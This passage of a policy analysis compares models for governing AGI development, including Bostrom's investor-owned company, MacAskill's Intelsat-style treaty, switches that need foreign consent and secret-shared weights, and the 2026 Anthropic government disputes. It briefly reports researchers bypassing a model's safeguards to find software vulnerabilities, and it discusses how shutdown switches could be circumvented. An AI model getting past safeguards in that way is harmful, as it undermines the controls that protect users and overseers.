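If all shares counted, other countries would have 25% of the votes, and the United States would need well over half of those to reach two thirds. If only voting shares counted, the United States would already have two thirds by itself. It might also start with two thirds because the 23% on sale would have no owners at first and so might carry no votes.

The founders' consent would then be the only check in the voting rules. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need five others. Even with the rest of the Five Eyes on its side, it would still need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Any four founders could block a decision, and New Zealand would count as much as Germany. This would give the allies real influence even though they have few votes.

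But MacAskill leaves this check out of the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. The draft denies votes to companies but doesn't say whether everyone else's share should be recalculated. Under one reading, the United States could therefore make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. Leaving out the check was probably a mistake, since MacAskill meant the draft to spell out his proposal and warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. One more sentence would fix it, and the allies would need to insist on it because a say in major decisions is the main thing they would gain from joining. MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, such as shut-down switches that every founder can use and model weights divided among the founders.

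Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's European members could wait for better terms because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that American dominance in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up power later. Allies who accepted a weak position at the start could then be in an even weaker one when the treaty was renegotiated.

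### Combining a treaty with open investment

Governments could combine a treaty organisation with a shareholder-owned company, as Intelsat did. Comsat sold $200 million of shares in June 1964, about $2 billion in today's money, and investors wanted more than it offered. When governments signed the Intelsat agreement two months later, Comsat had already ordered the first satellite.

Bostrom also allows for a company first and a treaty later. MacAskill starts with the treaty, but he then hires the same companies.

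In an AI version of Comsat, the US government might choose a listed AI company to manage the project and hold the American share. Investors in many countries could buy the company's stock, while allied governments would sit on a committee and vote on the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Private investors would provide much of the money, and foreign governments would get the formal power that Anthropic's shareholders lack.

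Under this arrangement, the company's directors would have to serve their shareholders while following the committee's instructions, and these duties would conflict whenever a profitable model looked unsafe. Founders who had kept control of their company, as Anthropic's did, would have to accept a higher authority. Investors would also know that governments could replace the company as manager, as they did with Comsat.

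The ban on outside development is the hardest part to combine with open investment, especially under OGI-N, which has competing companies. Under MacAskill's treaty, a company in a member country that didn't win a contract would need permission to continue frontier training, and its shareholders could lose much of their investment if the organisation refused. The organisation could reduce this problem by hiring all the leading companies, but it would then have to coordinate firms that are used to competing. OGI-1 fits the treaty better because it already assumes that the government favours one company.

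### The European Future AI Initiative

European governments have recently chosen a mixed arrangement for a much smaller project. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI is the joint laboratory that Telecompaper calls the European Future AI Lab, and it is due to start work in 2027.

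EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that practises open science. Its founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a type of legal body that several EU countries can create for a joint digital project. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals.

Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. They include Schwarz Digits, part of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip company AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is slightly less than half the number of chips in the Jupiter supercomputer.

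In the Élysée announcement, the founders say they want to keep talented researchers in Europe and pursue ideas beyond today's large language models. This research would be too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. They also hope it will lead to new companies, the only purpose that Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* mentions. An ambitious research institute could achieve all of these aims without building AGI.

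EFAI resembles the partnership that Popa-Fabre and colleagues proposed, since its members are pooling public computers and betting on new methods. Its membership is narrower, however, because all seven founding countries belong to the EU. Unlike Intelsat, it is a non-profit, and its commitment to open science is almost the opposite of MAGIC's secrecy.

The launch is good evidence that seven governments can agree to found a joint AI laboratory with private money, but they had to give up very little to do so. EFAI's founders have not promised to stop frontier training elsewhere, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced plans at the same Paris meeting to build their own computing capacity for advanced models. Members of MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI would have to accept limits on companies like these.

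## Political feasibility: who would have to agree

The more an arrangement restricts companies and governments, the more of them must agree to it. The most important are AI companies and their investors, the US government, US allies, and China. Each would have to accept something different under each model.

| | AI companies and investors | US government | US allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
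| OGI-N, much as it is now | Wider share ownership | Friendly foreign investors | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| OGI-1 in its full form | All but one merge or give up frontier work | Rival countries as shareholders, and limits on its own power to seize the company | A US company in the lead | A US company in the lead |
| Intelsat for AGI | Contract work in place of their own frontier models | A treaty, and allied consent to major decisions | A US majority, and no frontier training of their own | Nothing at first; later, no frontier training in return for benefits |
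| Partnership of mid-sized powers | A publicly funded competitor | Continued chip sales to the partnership | Shared costs and control | Another competitor |
| MAGIC | No advanced training | No advanced training at home | No advanced training at home | No advanced training at home |

Accepting an arrangement is easier than keeping to it for years. Bostrom expects the strain on it to be greatest near an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. A government would also gain the most from breaking the arrangement at that point.

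Intelsat kept its members' support for a long time but eventually lost it. According to Forethought, it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Members then launched their own domestic and regional systems, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because rich countries no longer backed it.

A company can lose support too. Bostrom worries that the public might come to resent an AGI company owned entirely by private investors, so he would like states and pension funds to hold some of the shares. He adds that the company's directors would have a business reason to give some tools away or pay for scientific research.

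### Would AI companies block an international organisation?

One reason Bostrom considers OGI more realistic is that today's AI companies would probably prefer it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI companies, their staff and their investors would lose from an international organisation.
2. They are powerful enough to stop one.
3. OGI is close to what they are already doing, so they have little reason to stop it.
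4. OGI is therefore more feasible.

Companies would clearly lose under MAGIC, which would shut down their frontier work. It is less obvious that they would lose under MacAskill's plan, which would hire them, but Bostrom argues that contract work may appeal to AI companies less than pursuing AGI on their own. Anthropic's valuation suggests he is right. The company was worth more than $1 trillion at its offer price, and investors were buying into a business that owns its models and decides how to sell them. As a contractor, it would earn a fee, and the organisation would own the models.

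MacAskill tries to make up for this. He wants much larger training runs partly to attract companies, and he lets them buy equity to make the plan easier for the private sector to accept. His draft treaty also invites companies worth over $1 trillion to join as non-voting members.

Some companies might benefit. One that was falling behind could prefer a secure contract to losing the race. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, which a treaty could bring about. But the companies most likely to reach AGI first would lose the most, and they are also the ones an international organisation would most want to hire.

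A government can pass over a company with a technical lead, as the United States did with satellite communications. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. It led in several of the necessary technologies, and letting it go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to get an international network. But officials wanted a system that also served poor countries, where AT&T had little commercial reason to go, and they didn't want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a politically important matter. The Defense Department had argued for private ownership because it feared that legislation would take longer, which is close to Bostrom's case for OGI. The government settled on a private company, Comsat, over which it kept some influence. That required a law, which Congress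 passed 15 months after President Kennedy announced the plan.

A powerful company can't always block a government's plan, especially if the government compensates it, as Congress did by reserving half of Comsat's shares for telecommunications companies. But AI companies are in a stronger position than AT&T was. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the rockets, whereas private companies now own almost all the AI chips and employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models. They would also have free-market allies such as the R Street Institute, which opposes even partial government ownership. AI companies could probably defeat a plan that the US government only half supported, but not one it was determined to carry out, so the government's consent matters more than theirs.

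The claim that OGI is close to the present path is true of OGI-N but much less true of the features that distinguish full OGI from the status quo. Large Chinese shareholdings and a binding promise not to nationalise AI companies would need the US government's agreement, so the companies' support would not be enough. The companies also don't favour every part of the model, since founders have so far been unwilling to sell control.

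The argument therefore shows that a mild version of OGI is easier to adopt than an international organisation, but it doesn't show this for the full version. OGI does have the advantage that governments and companies can adopt it gradually. Each new foreign investor puts a little more of the model into practice, whereas a ban on frontier training that only some countries obey mainly helps the countries that ignore it.

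### Why the United States might join

A government that can override its companies still needs a reason to do so. In the 1960s the United States had several reasons to commit to a shared satellite system. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Its allies put little pressure on it, and it made the commitment before consulting them.

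For AGI, MacAskill thinks the attractions would be money, talent and chips. The money is less attractive to the US government than it sounds, because founders would invest in proportion to their equity and the US would put up more than half of the capital. Private investors now pay for most American AI development, so the government would save money under this plan only if it would otherwise have run a national project.

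The argument about talent is somewhat stronger. Foreign researchers might become nervous about helping a single country dominate the world. MacAskill also thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to join a government project, and that an international project could more easily recruit them and persuade them to accept strict security rules.

His best argument is about chips. Forethought describes ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan as currently irreplaceable. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the chips. Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential equipment, materials and components. A treaty could give the project priority for new chips and commit suppliers in member countries not to sell to countries outside the agreement, potentially including China and Russia. It could also give ASML and TSMC enough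 certainty about future orders to expand.

The same dependence would let allies put pressure on Washington. They could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start their own AGI programme. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. He accepts that many of these threats are far from likely today, but thinks they might not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by agreeing and would keep control of most decisions.

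This may overestimate the allies' strength. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so the allies would negotiate without the country where TSMC is based. A ban on new machines would also take time to have an effect, because factories could keep using their existing ones. Meanwhile, the allies' own companies would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate against countries that rely on it for defence. Forethought adds that American dependence could end if the United States built up its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI.

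Allies would have a better chance if they acted together. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, after they considered building a rival system and realised they lacked the technology. Their weak position helped make the talks quick. Allies with more leverage might hold out for better terms, which would delay the project.

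MacAskill thinks the outcome depends heavily on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will care mostly about sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, with the economy doubling every year, they may be willing to give up much more, and the allies' more extreme threats become more credible. He considers the project more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but thinks they are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet.

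Even this may be too optimistic. A president who expected AGI to bring enormous power would have more reason to want allied help, but also more reason to keep that power for the United States. The plan depends on American leaders both believing in AGI and fearing the consequences of pursuing it alone.

The Trump administration showed little sign of that fear in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation" in remarks at the UN, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The administration has since begun to call AI "super intelligence", but this is weak evidence that its view has changed, because Trump introduced the term after complaining that he disliked the word AI.

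### Why other countries might join, with or without the United States

Other governments have a simpler reason to join MacAskill's organisation: they might otherwise have no say over AGI. Bostrom adds that they may prefer an Intelsat-type body for tax reasons as well as for its greater legitimacy. An American company pays most of its tax in the United States, so the US government takes a share of the profits before foreign shareholders do. Members of an international organisation would have a better chance of negotiating an exemption. The same tax revenue gives the United States a reason to prefer OGI.

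These preferences matter less than they might because OGI mostly doesn't need the allies' permission. American companies can sell shares to willing investors whatever other governments think.

Mid-sized countries could avoid needing American consent by starting a partnership without the United States. Popa-Fabre and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. Countries could buy access to the best American and Chinese models, but the supplier could cut them off. They could use open models, which anyone can download, but these lag behind, and security agencies may press companies to stop releasing the most capable ones. Or each country could support its own national company, which would be expensive and would duplicate work. Popa-Fabre and colleagues conclude that only a partnership can keep up with the frontier and protect its members' independence at a price they can afford. Unlike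 the alternatives, however, such a partnership does not yet exist, so their favourable assessment of it is partly a forecast.

The partnership's great political advantage is that governments can support it without believing AGI is near. Popa-Fabre and colleagues point out that even if it never reached the frontier, members would gain computing infrastructure, good datasets and researchers who might otherwise have gone abroad. If AI progress stalled, the investment would still serve national priorities. EFAI, the new European laboratory, offers its members similar benefits.

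The partnership would run on American chips, so it would still need the United States to keep selling them. That is much easier to secure than a signed treaty, but also easier to lose, because an American president could restrict exports if the partnership began to look like a serious rival.

The two routes might work best together. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI", named after the aircraft manufacturer that European governments set up to compete with American companies, among the threats that could lead the United States to negotiate. A working partnership would make that threat more credible than the Europeans' threat was in the Intelsat talks.

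### Would a crisis help both models equally?

Bostrom replies that a crisis might help OGI as much as it would help a joint project. He imagines a US company so far ahead that nobody could hope to catch it. In that scenario, competing would only use up time the company needed to make its AI safe.

In that case, the two models may be equally feasible, but mainly because the other countries have no good alternative. A company with an unbeatable lead has less need to offer its rivals anything, and its government has less reason to let them buy a large stake.

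Suppose instead that American and Chinese systems were about equally capable, and a serious accident convinced both governments that racing was too dangerous. Each might agree to stop if the other did. But China would have little reason to give up its position to a company under American law when it could hold out for joint control.

Bostrom grants that China might be more willing to close its AGI projects in favour of a body like Intelsat than an American company, even if China could invest in the company on equal terms and were assured that the US government would respect the company's independence. He also calls merging everyone's efforts into one project "quite remote" for now.

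Governments could strengthen the assurances with treaties, or with switches that let other countries shut down the company's data centres, but they would have to negotiate each of these. Each step the company took to reassure China would also make it more like an international organisation, and weaken the argument that a company is easier to set up.

Bostrom's doubt also assumes a more equal organisation than the one MacAskill proposes. MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder. If China agreed to stop frontier training, his plan would reserve only about 1% of the equity for it, roughly the same as for India, although China could try to buy more. Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy perhaps 20% of AGI Corp. OGI might offer China more money, but China couldn't block a decision that the United States and all its allies supported under either plan. An organisation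 that gave China equal power might win its consent, but it would be much harder to persuade the United States to accept it.

### What governments have said about international control

The US government has consistently rejected global governance of AI in public. In September 2025 Kratsios told a UN debate that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Axios, 2025). A US government statement to the UN that year called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". In February 2026 Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Trump again rejected global regulation in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

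These statements almost rule out American support for MAGIC or a UN project under the present administration. They are less decisive against MacAskill's plan, because they aren't directed at small coalitions in which the United States holds most of the votes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as supporting "likeminded nations working together". Even so, MacAskill's treaty would require American companies to ask an international organisation for permission to train large models. The Trump administration, whose term runs until January 2029, seems very unlikely to agree to that.

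The United States has also been leaving international organisations. In 2025 it announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, which it had rejoined only in 2023. Allies would have to consider that a later president might leave an AGI treaty just as easily. That risk is a better argument for MacAskill's physical safeguards, such as dividing the model weights among the founders, than for having no treaty.

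China has taken the opposite position. CSIS thinks China sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the organisation will be based in Shanghai.

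This shows that a large group of countries can agree on a new intergovernmental AI body. But its stated aims are cooperation and governance, not building AGI, so its members had much less to give up than MAGIC's would. China's choice to host the body also fits Bostrom's suspicion that China would prefer a joint body to an American company, though it is easier for a country to join its own organisation than another country's.

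### What the United States and China have agreed

When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists both commitments in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published almost the same words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese version. The next exchange will take place in November according to the Chinese text, and "by November" according to the American one.

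The results of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November are less clear. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his view and not as something he and Trump agreed.

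An understanding on military AI would have some precedent. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that little cooperation had followed.

The two countries have firmly committed only to talk and to report incidents. These commitments don't limit what either country may build, and governments could keep them under any of the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the talks to take at least one or two years and to produce several modest measures, such as technical exchanges on testing and cooperation against cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Such measures fall far short of merging two national AI programmes, which supports Bostrom's view that a merger is remote.

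It gives little reason for optimism about full OGI either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already testing the truce the day after the Shenzhen meeting. A government that tries to keep advanced chips out of China is unlikely to welcome Chinese ownership of a fifth of its leading AI company.

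## Whether the host government would keep its promises

Even if the United States welcomed foreign investors, they would have to trust its government for years. They would pay at the start, when the company needs their money, but the government could seize the company, tax away its profits or cut foreigners off from its models at any time afterwards. It would be most tempted to do so once the company had AGI.

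Suppose foreigners own 30% of an American company worth $1 trillion. If the government took their shares, it would gain $300 billion but badly damage its reputation with investors. If AGI raised the company's value to $20 trillion, the same shares would be worth $6 trillion, but the damage to the government's reputation might be no greater. The government might also care less about its reputation by then, because a country with AGI could need less foreign capital. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares or stay away.

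An international organisation has the same problem. In MacAskill's plan, eight other founders would help pay for models that mostly American contractors would train, probably in American data centres. The United States could leave the treaty and keep whatever was on its territory. The other members could lose more than foreign shareholders would, because they would also have stopped their own frontier training. A country that only owns shares in an American company can keep supporting its own AI companies.

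### Taking the value without taking the shares

In the full version of OGI, the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. But the government has other ways to control a company, and Bostrom describes how it already uses many of these on defence contractors. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company put government orders ahead of other customers', in extreme cases at controlled prices. It can also place its own staff in factories, decide who gets a security clearance, and restrict what foreign investors may vote on or know. If a government used all these powers against an AGI company, the shareholders could keep their shares but receive little of the profit.

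Defence contractors have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AGI company could lobby too, but it would employ few people for its size, so fewer members of Congress would have local jobs to defend. Bostrom suggests that the company might avoid a shutdown by warning about Chinese competition. That warning could backfire, since a government that fears China also has a reason to take control of the company.

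### What could hold the government to its word

The simplest protection Bostrom lists is a public pledge that leaders repeat from time to time. A pledge helps in ordinary times because officials who want to interfere must explain why they are contradicting the president. But breaking it has few consequences, and it doesn't bind the next president.

Laws and treaties are harder to abandon, but Congress can repeal its own laws, and in American courts a later law overrides an earlier treaty. Other countries could demand compensation or retaliate, but this would matter only if the United States still needed something from them. The US Constitution already requires the government to pay for property it takes, including property owned by citizens of friendly countries, but owners usually get nothing when a regulation merely makes their company less valuable.

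The company could also keep data centres, model weights and other intellectual property abroad, as oil and mining companies do with some of their assets when they distrust a host government. If the United States broke its promises, the countries hosting the data centres could seize them. This arrangement would work better for data centres than for weights, because the US government would still have a copy of the weights. The US government could also give orders to the company's managers in California, who control the foreign sites. Each site abroad would also depend on another government keeping its promises.

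Bostrom also relies on influential shareholders to lobby against a seizure. This protection would fail if the government compensated powerful American shareholders but left foreign ones with nothing, or if the influential shareholders cared more about other interests, such as government contracts or a stake in a competitor.

### Data centres that need foreign consent

Bostrom also suggests giving other countries a way to switch off American data centres. Each country would use its own cryptographic key to send signed messages at regular intervals, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived.

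Suppose nine countries have keys and the data centres need messages from any six to keep running. The data centres can keep running if three countries refuse, but they stop if four refuse, because only five messages arrive. In general, with M countries and N required messages, it takes M − N + 1 refusals to stop the data centres.

The table shows how much depends on the number chosen, assuming that the United States has one of the nine keys.

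| Messages needed | Refusals that stop the data centres | Allies the United States needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |

In Bostrom's own illustration, any two thirds of the countries can stop the data centres. With nine countries, stopping them takes six refusals, so the data centres can keep running with messages from only four. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan held the keys, the United States and the other four Five Eyes countries could keep the data centres running by themselves. They could not do so if the rule instead required six countries to agree to continue.

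The main weakness is that the US government could send people into the buildings to disable the switch or copy the weights to a data centre without one. To prevent this, engineers would have to build the switch into the chips, make it very hard to tamper with, and install it everywhere the model could run. They would also have to choose how often the messages must arrive. With monthly messages, the government might have weeks to find a way around the switch, but with hourly messages, a broken cable could stop the data centres.

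Countries might also be reluctant to use the switch, because they would lose their own income and access, and a rival project might take the lead. On the other hand, four countries with an unrelated grievance could threaten a shutdown to get what they wanted.

### Dividing the model weights

MacAskill's idea of dividing the weights among the founders has a similar purpose. The founders could use a cryptographic method called secret sharing to encode the weights in nine pieces, so that any six are enough to recover them and any five reveal nothing. This is better than cutting the file into nine pieces, because then any one founder could ruin the model by losing its piece.

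Dividing the weights protects a model much better in storage than in daily use. To run the model on ordinary chips, someone has to put the pieces together, and whoever controls the data centre where this happens can then copy the whole model. Computing with the pieces still apart is possible but takes a great deal more computation. The United States might not even need the old weights if it had enough chips and engineers to train a new model, in which case dividing them would only delay it.

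### Shareholders' protection compared with a treaty's

Established property law and a formal treaty protect against different risks. Bostrom prefers to rely on property law, though he accepts that a treaty could be stronger in some ways.

Shareholders are better protected against outright seizure. A foreign fund can sue without first persuading its own government to start a diplomatic dispute. It also owns the same kind of shares as many Americans, who would sue and lobby alongside it. Bostrom argues that an organisation owned only by governments would lack these allies. The organisation MacAskill proposes would have some of them, because companies and individuals could buy equity in it.

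Unlike shares, a treaty can protect access by guaranteeing members the use of the models and a say in their release. If the United States then cut members off, it would be breaking an agreement with other governments, not merely disappointing investors. No international court could force it to comply, so the guarantee would depend on how the other members could retaliate. The Netherlands could threaten to stop exporting chip-making machines, but New Zealand has no comparable leverage.

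Governments could use both protections, but they would probably have to negotiate any right of access before AGI arrived, while the United States still needed their money or equipment.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government had two serious disputes with Anthropic. They are useful evidence of how the government treats a leading AI company, although it had never promised Anthropic the protections that OGI calls for.

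One dispute began over a military contract. Anthropic did not allow the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

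On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out.

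Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have crippled the company, because Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power, both do business with the military. The government could have done nearly as much harm as a seizure without taking any shares.

Anthropic sued in March, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the measures later that month. In August she ruled them illegal. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

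The company lost a narrower case. In March Hegseth also formally determined that Claude was a risk to the Pentagon's own systems, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

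Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

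Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors work on them, but it may not impose a general ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The restriction that survived is much less worrying for investors, because a government that stops buying a product has not taken anything from the company's owners, even if its reasons are bad.

### The order that took two models offline

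The other dispute affected every user of Anthropic's best models. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees.

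The Commerce Department had used export controls, the rules that limit what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also described it as an escalation. Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, Trump had signed an executive order that made government vetting of new models voluntary.

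Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but dozens of security executives also signed a letter that called this ability normal for any model that can write secure code.

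The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, lend them technical staff and provide computing power for government testing. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

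Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This makes it less likely that the June order was only a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. It also means investors could not have avoided the risk simply by choosing a company on better terms with Washington.

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show that a large investor won't necessarily keep the government away from a company. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Yet *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon took its researchers' finding to the White House. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. But it also sells rival models, so its interests differed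 from those of an ordinary shareholder. The episode doesn't show that Amazon would accept a seizure of its shares.

An international organisation would be at least as exposed to such an order. If its contractors were American companies, the order would bar most member countries' citizens from using the model, including any who worked on the project, even though their governments would partly own it.

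### Public stakes and nationalisation

Neither dispute changed who owned Anthropic. Separately, on 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case a few days earlier.

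In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a version of this. Under his proposal, leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

The effect on investors would depend on what the government paid. If it bought shares at their market value, the other shareholders would lose nothing. If each company issued free shares that gave the government 5%, everyone else's holding would shrink by a twentieth. GIC's 1% of Anthropic, for example, would become 0.95%. This would amount to a one-off tax on both American and foreign owners. The government already has a larger claim through the 21% federal tax on company profits.

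A public stake might make the remaining shares safer, since the government would lose money by harming the company. Bostrom lists government purchases of stock among the ways to help an AGI company. But a 5% stake is too small to restrain a government tempted to take everything. A company might also struggle to refuse free shares to a government that had recently forced a competitor's best model offline. If the government could get 5% this way, it might ask for more when the shares became more valuable.

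Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in October. That would go much further than Trump's "partnership", which would leave private investors in place. When Anthropic listed in November, it had no special class of shares for the government.

### Can the United States bind itself?

Some critics of OGI argue that even the US government can't credibly promise to leave AGI companies alone. Bostrom has replied that this would make the model less likely to be adopted, not less desirable. He also points to strong demand for US government bonds as a sign that investors still expect the United States to keep its financial promises.

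His distinction is fair, but it doesn't help OGI much in a comparison that includes political feasibility. A doubtful promise also makes the model less desirable. If a rival country gave up its own AGI project, bought shares and then lost them, it would be worse off than if it had never invested.

How the United States treats its bondholders is also a poor guide to how it would treat an AGI company. A bondholder is owed fixed sums on fixed dates, so everyone can see whether the government has paid. Because the government borrows constantly, a default would hurt it at once. Shareholders are owed only a share of whatever profits the company makes. An export order can reduce those profits without breaking any promise to shareholders, and the government could take AI models offline at any time while still paying every bondholder on time.

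Anthropic's listing is better evidence for Bostrom. Investors bought its shares in November knowing about the June order and the Pentagon's court victory, so they evidently thought the risk was worth taking at that price. But most of them were in countries on good terms with the United States, and they could sell on any trading day. China would need to trust the United States for much longer, including when breaking the promise would be most profitable.

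The government's actions in 2026 differed in what they affected.

| Measure | Ownership | Access to models | Operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Unchanged | Contractors | Threatened major suppliers and customers | Judge blocked it in March and ruled it illegal in August |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems | Unchanged | Pentagon systems only | Lost military business | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic sought a rehearing |
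| June export order | Unchanged | Foreigners by law, everyone in practice | Also covered foreign employees | Government lifted it after 18 days |
| Public stakes | Would change | Unchanged | Possible government influence | Proposals |

These events support Bostrom's reliance on existing law fairly well. The government took nobody's shares, and a judge stopped the most destructive measure within about a month. But her final ruling took six months, which could be far too slow if AI were improving very quickly. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but even that could matter a great deal to a country that depended on an American AGI for its defence.

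The larger difficulty is that the June order might not have broken the promises in OGI. By design, the host government can still block dangerous products under the model, and Bostrom accepts that it may restrict sales abroad for military reasons. After the June shutdown, David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to AI models from their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative.

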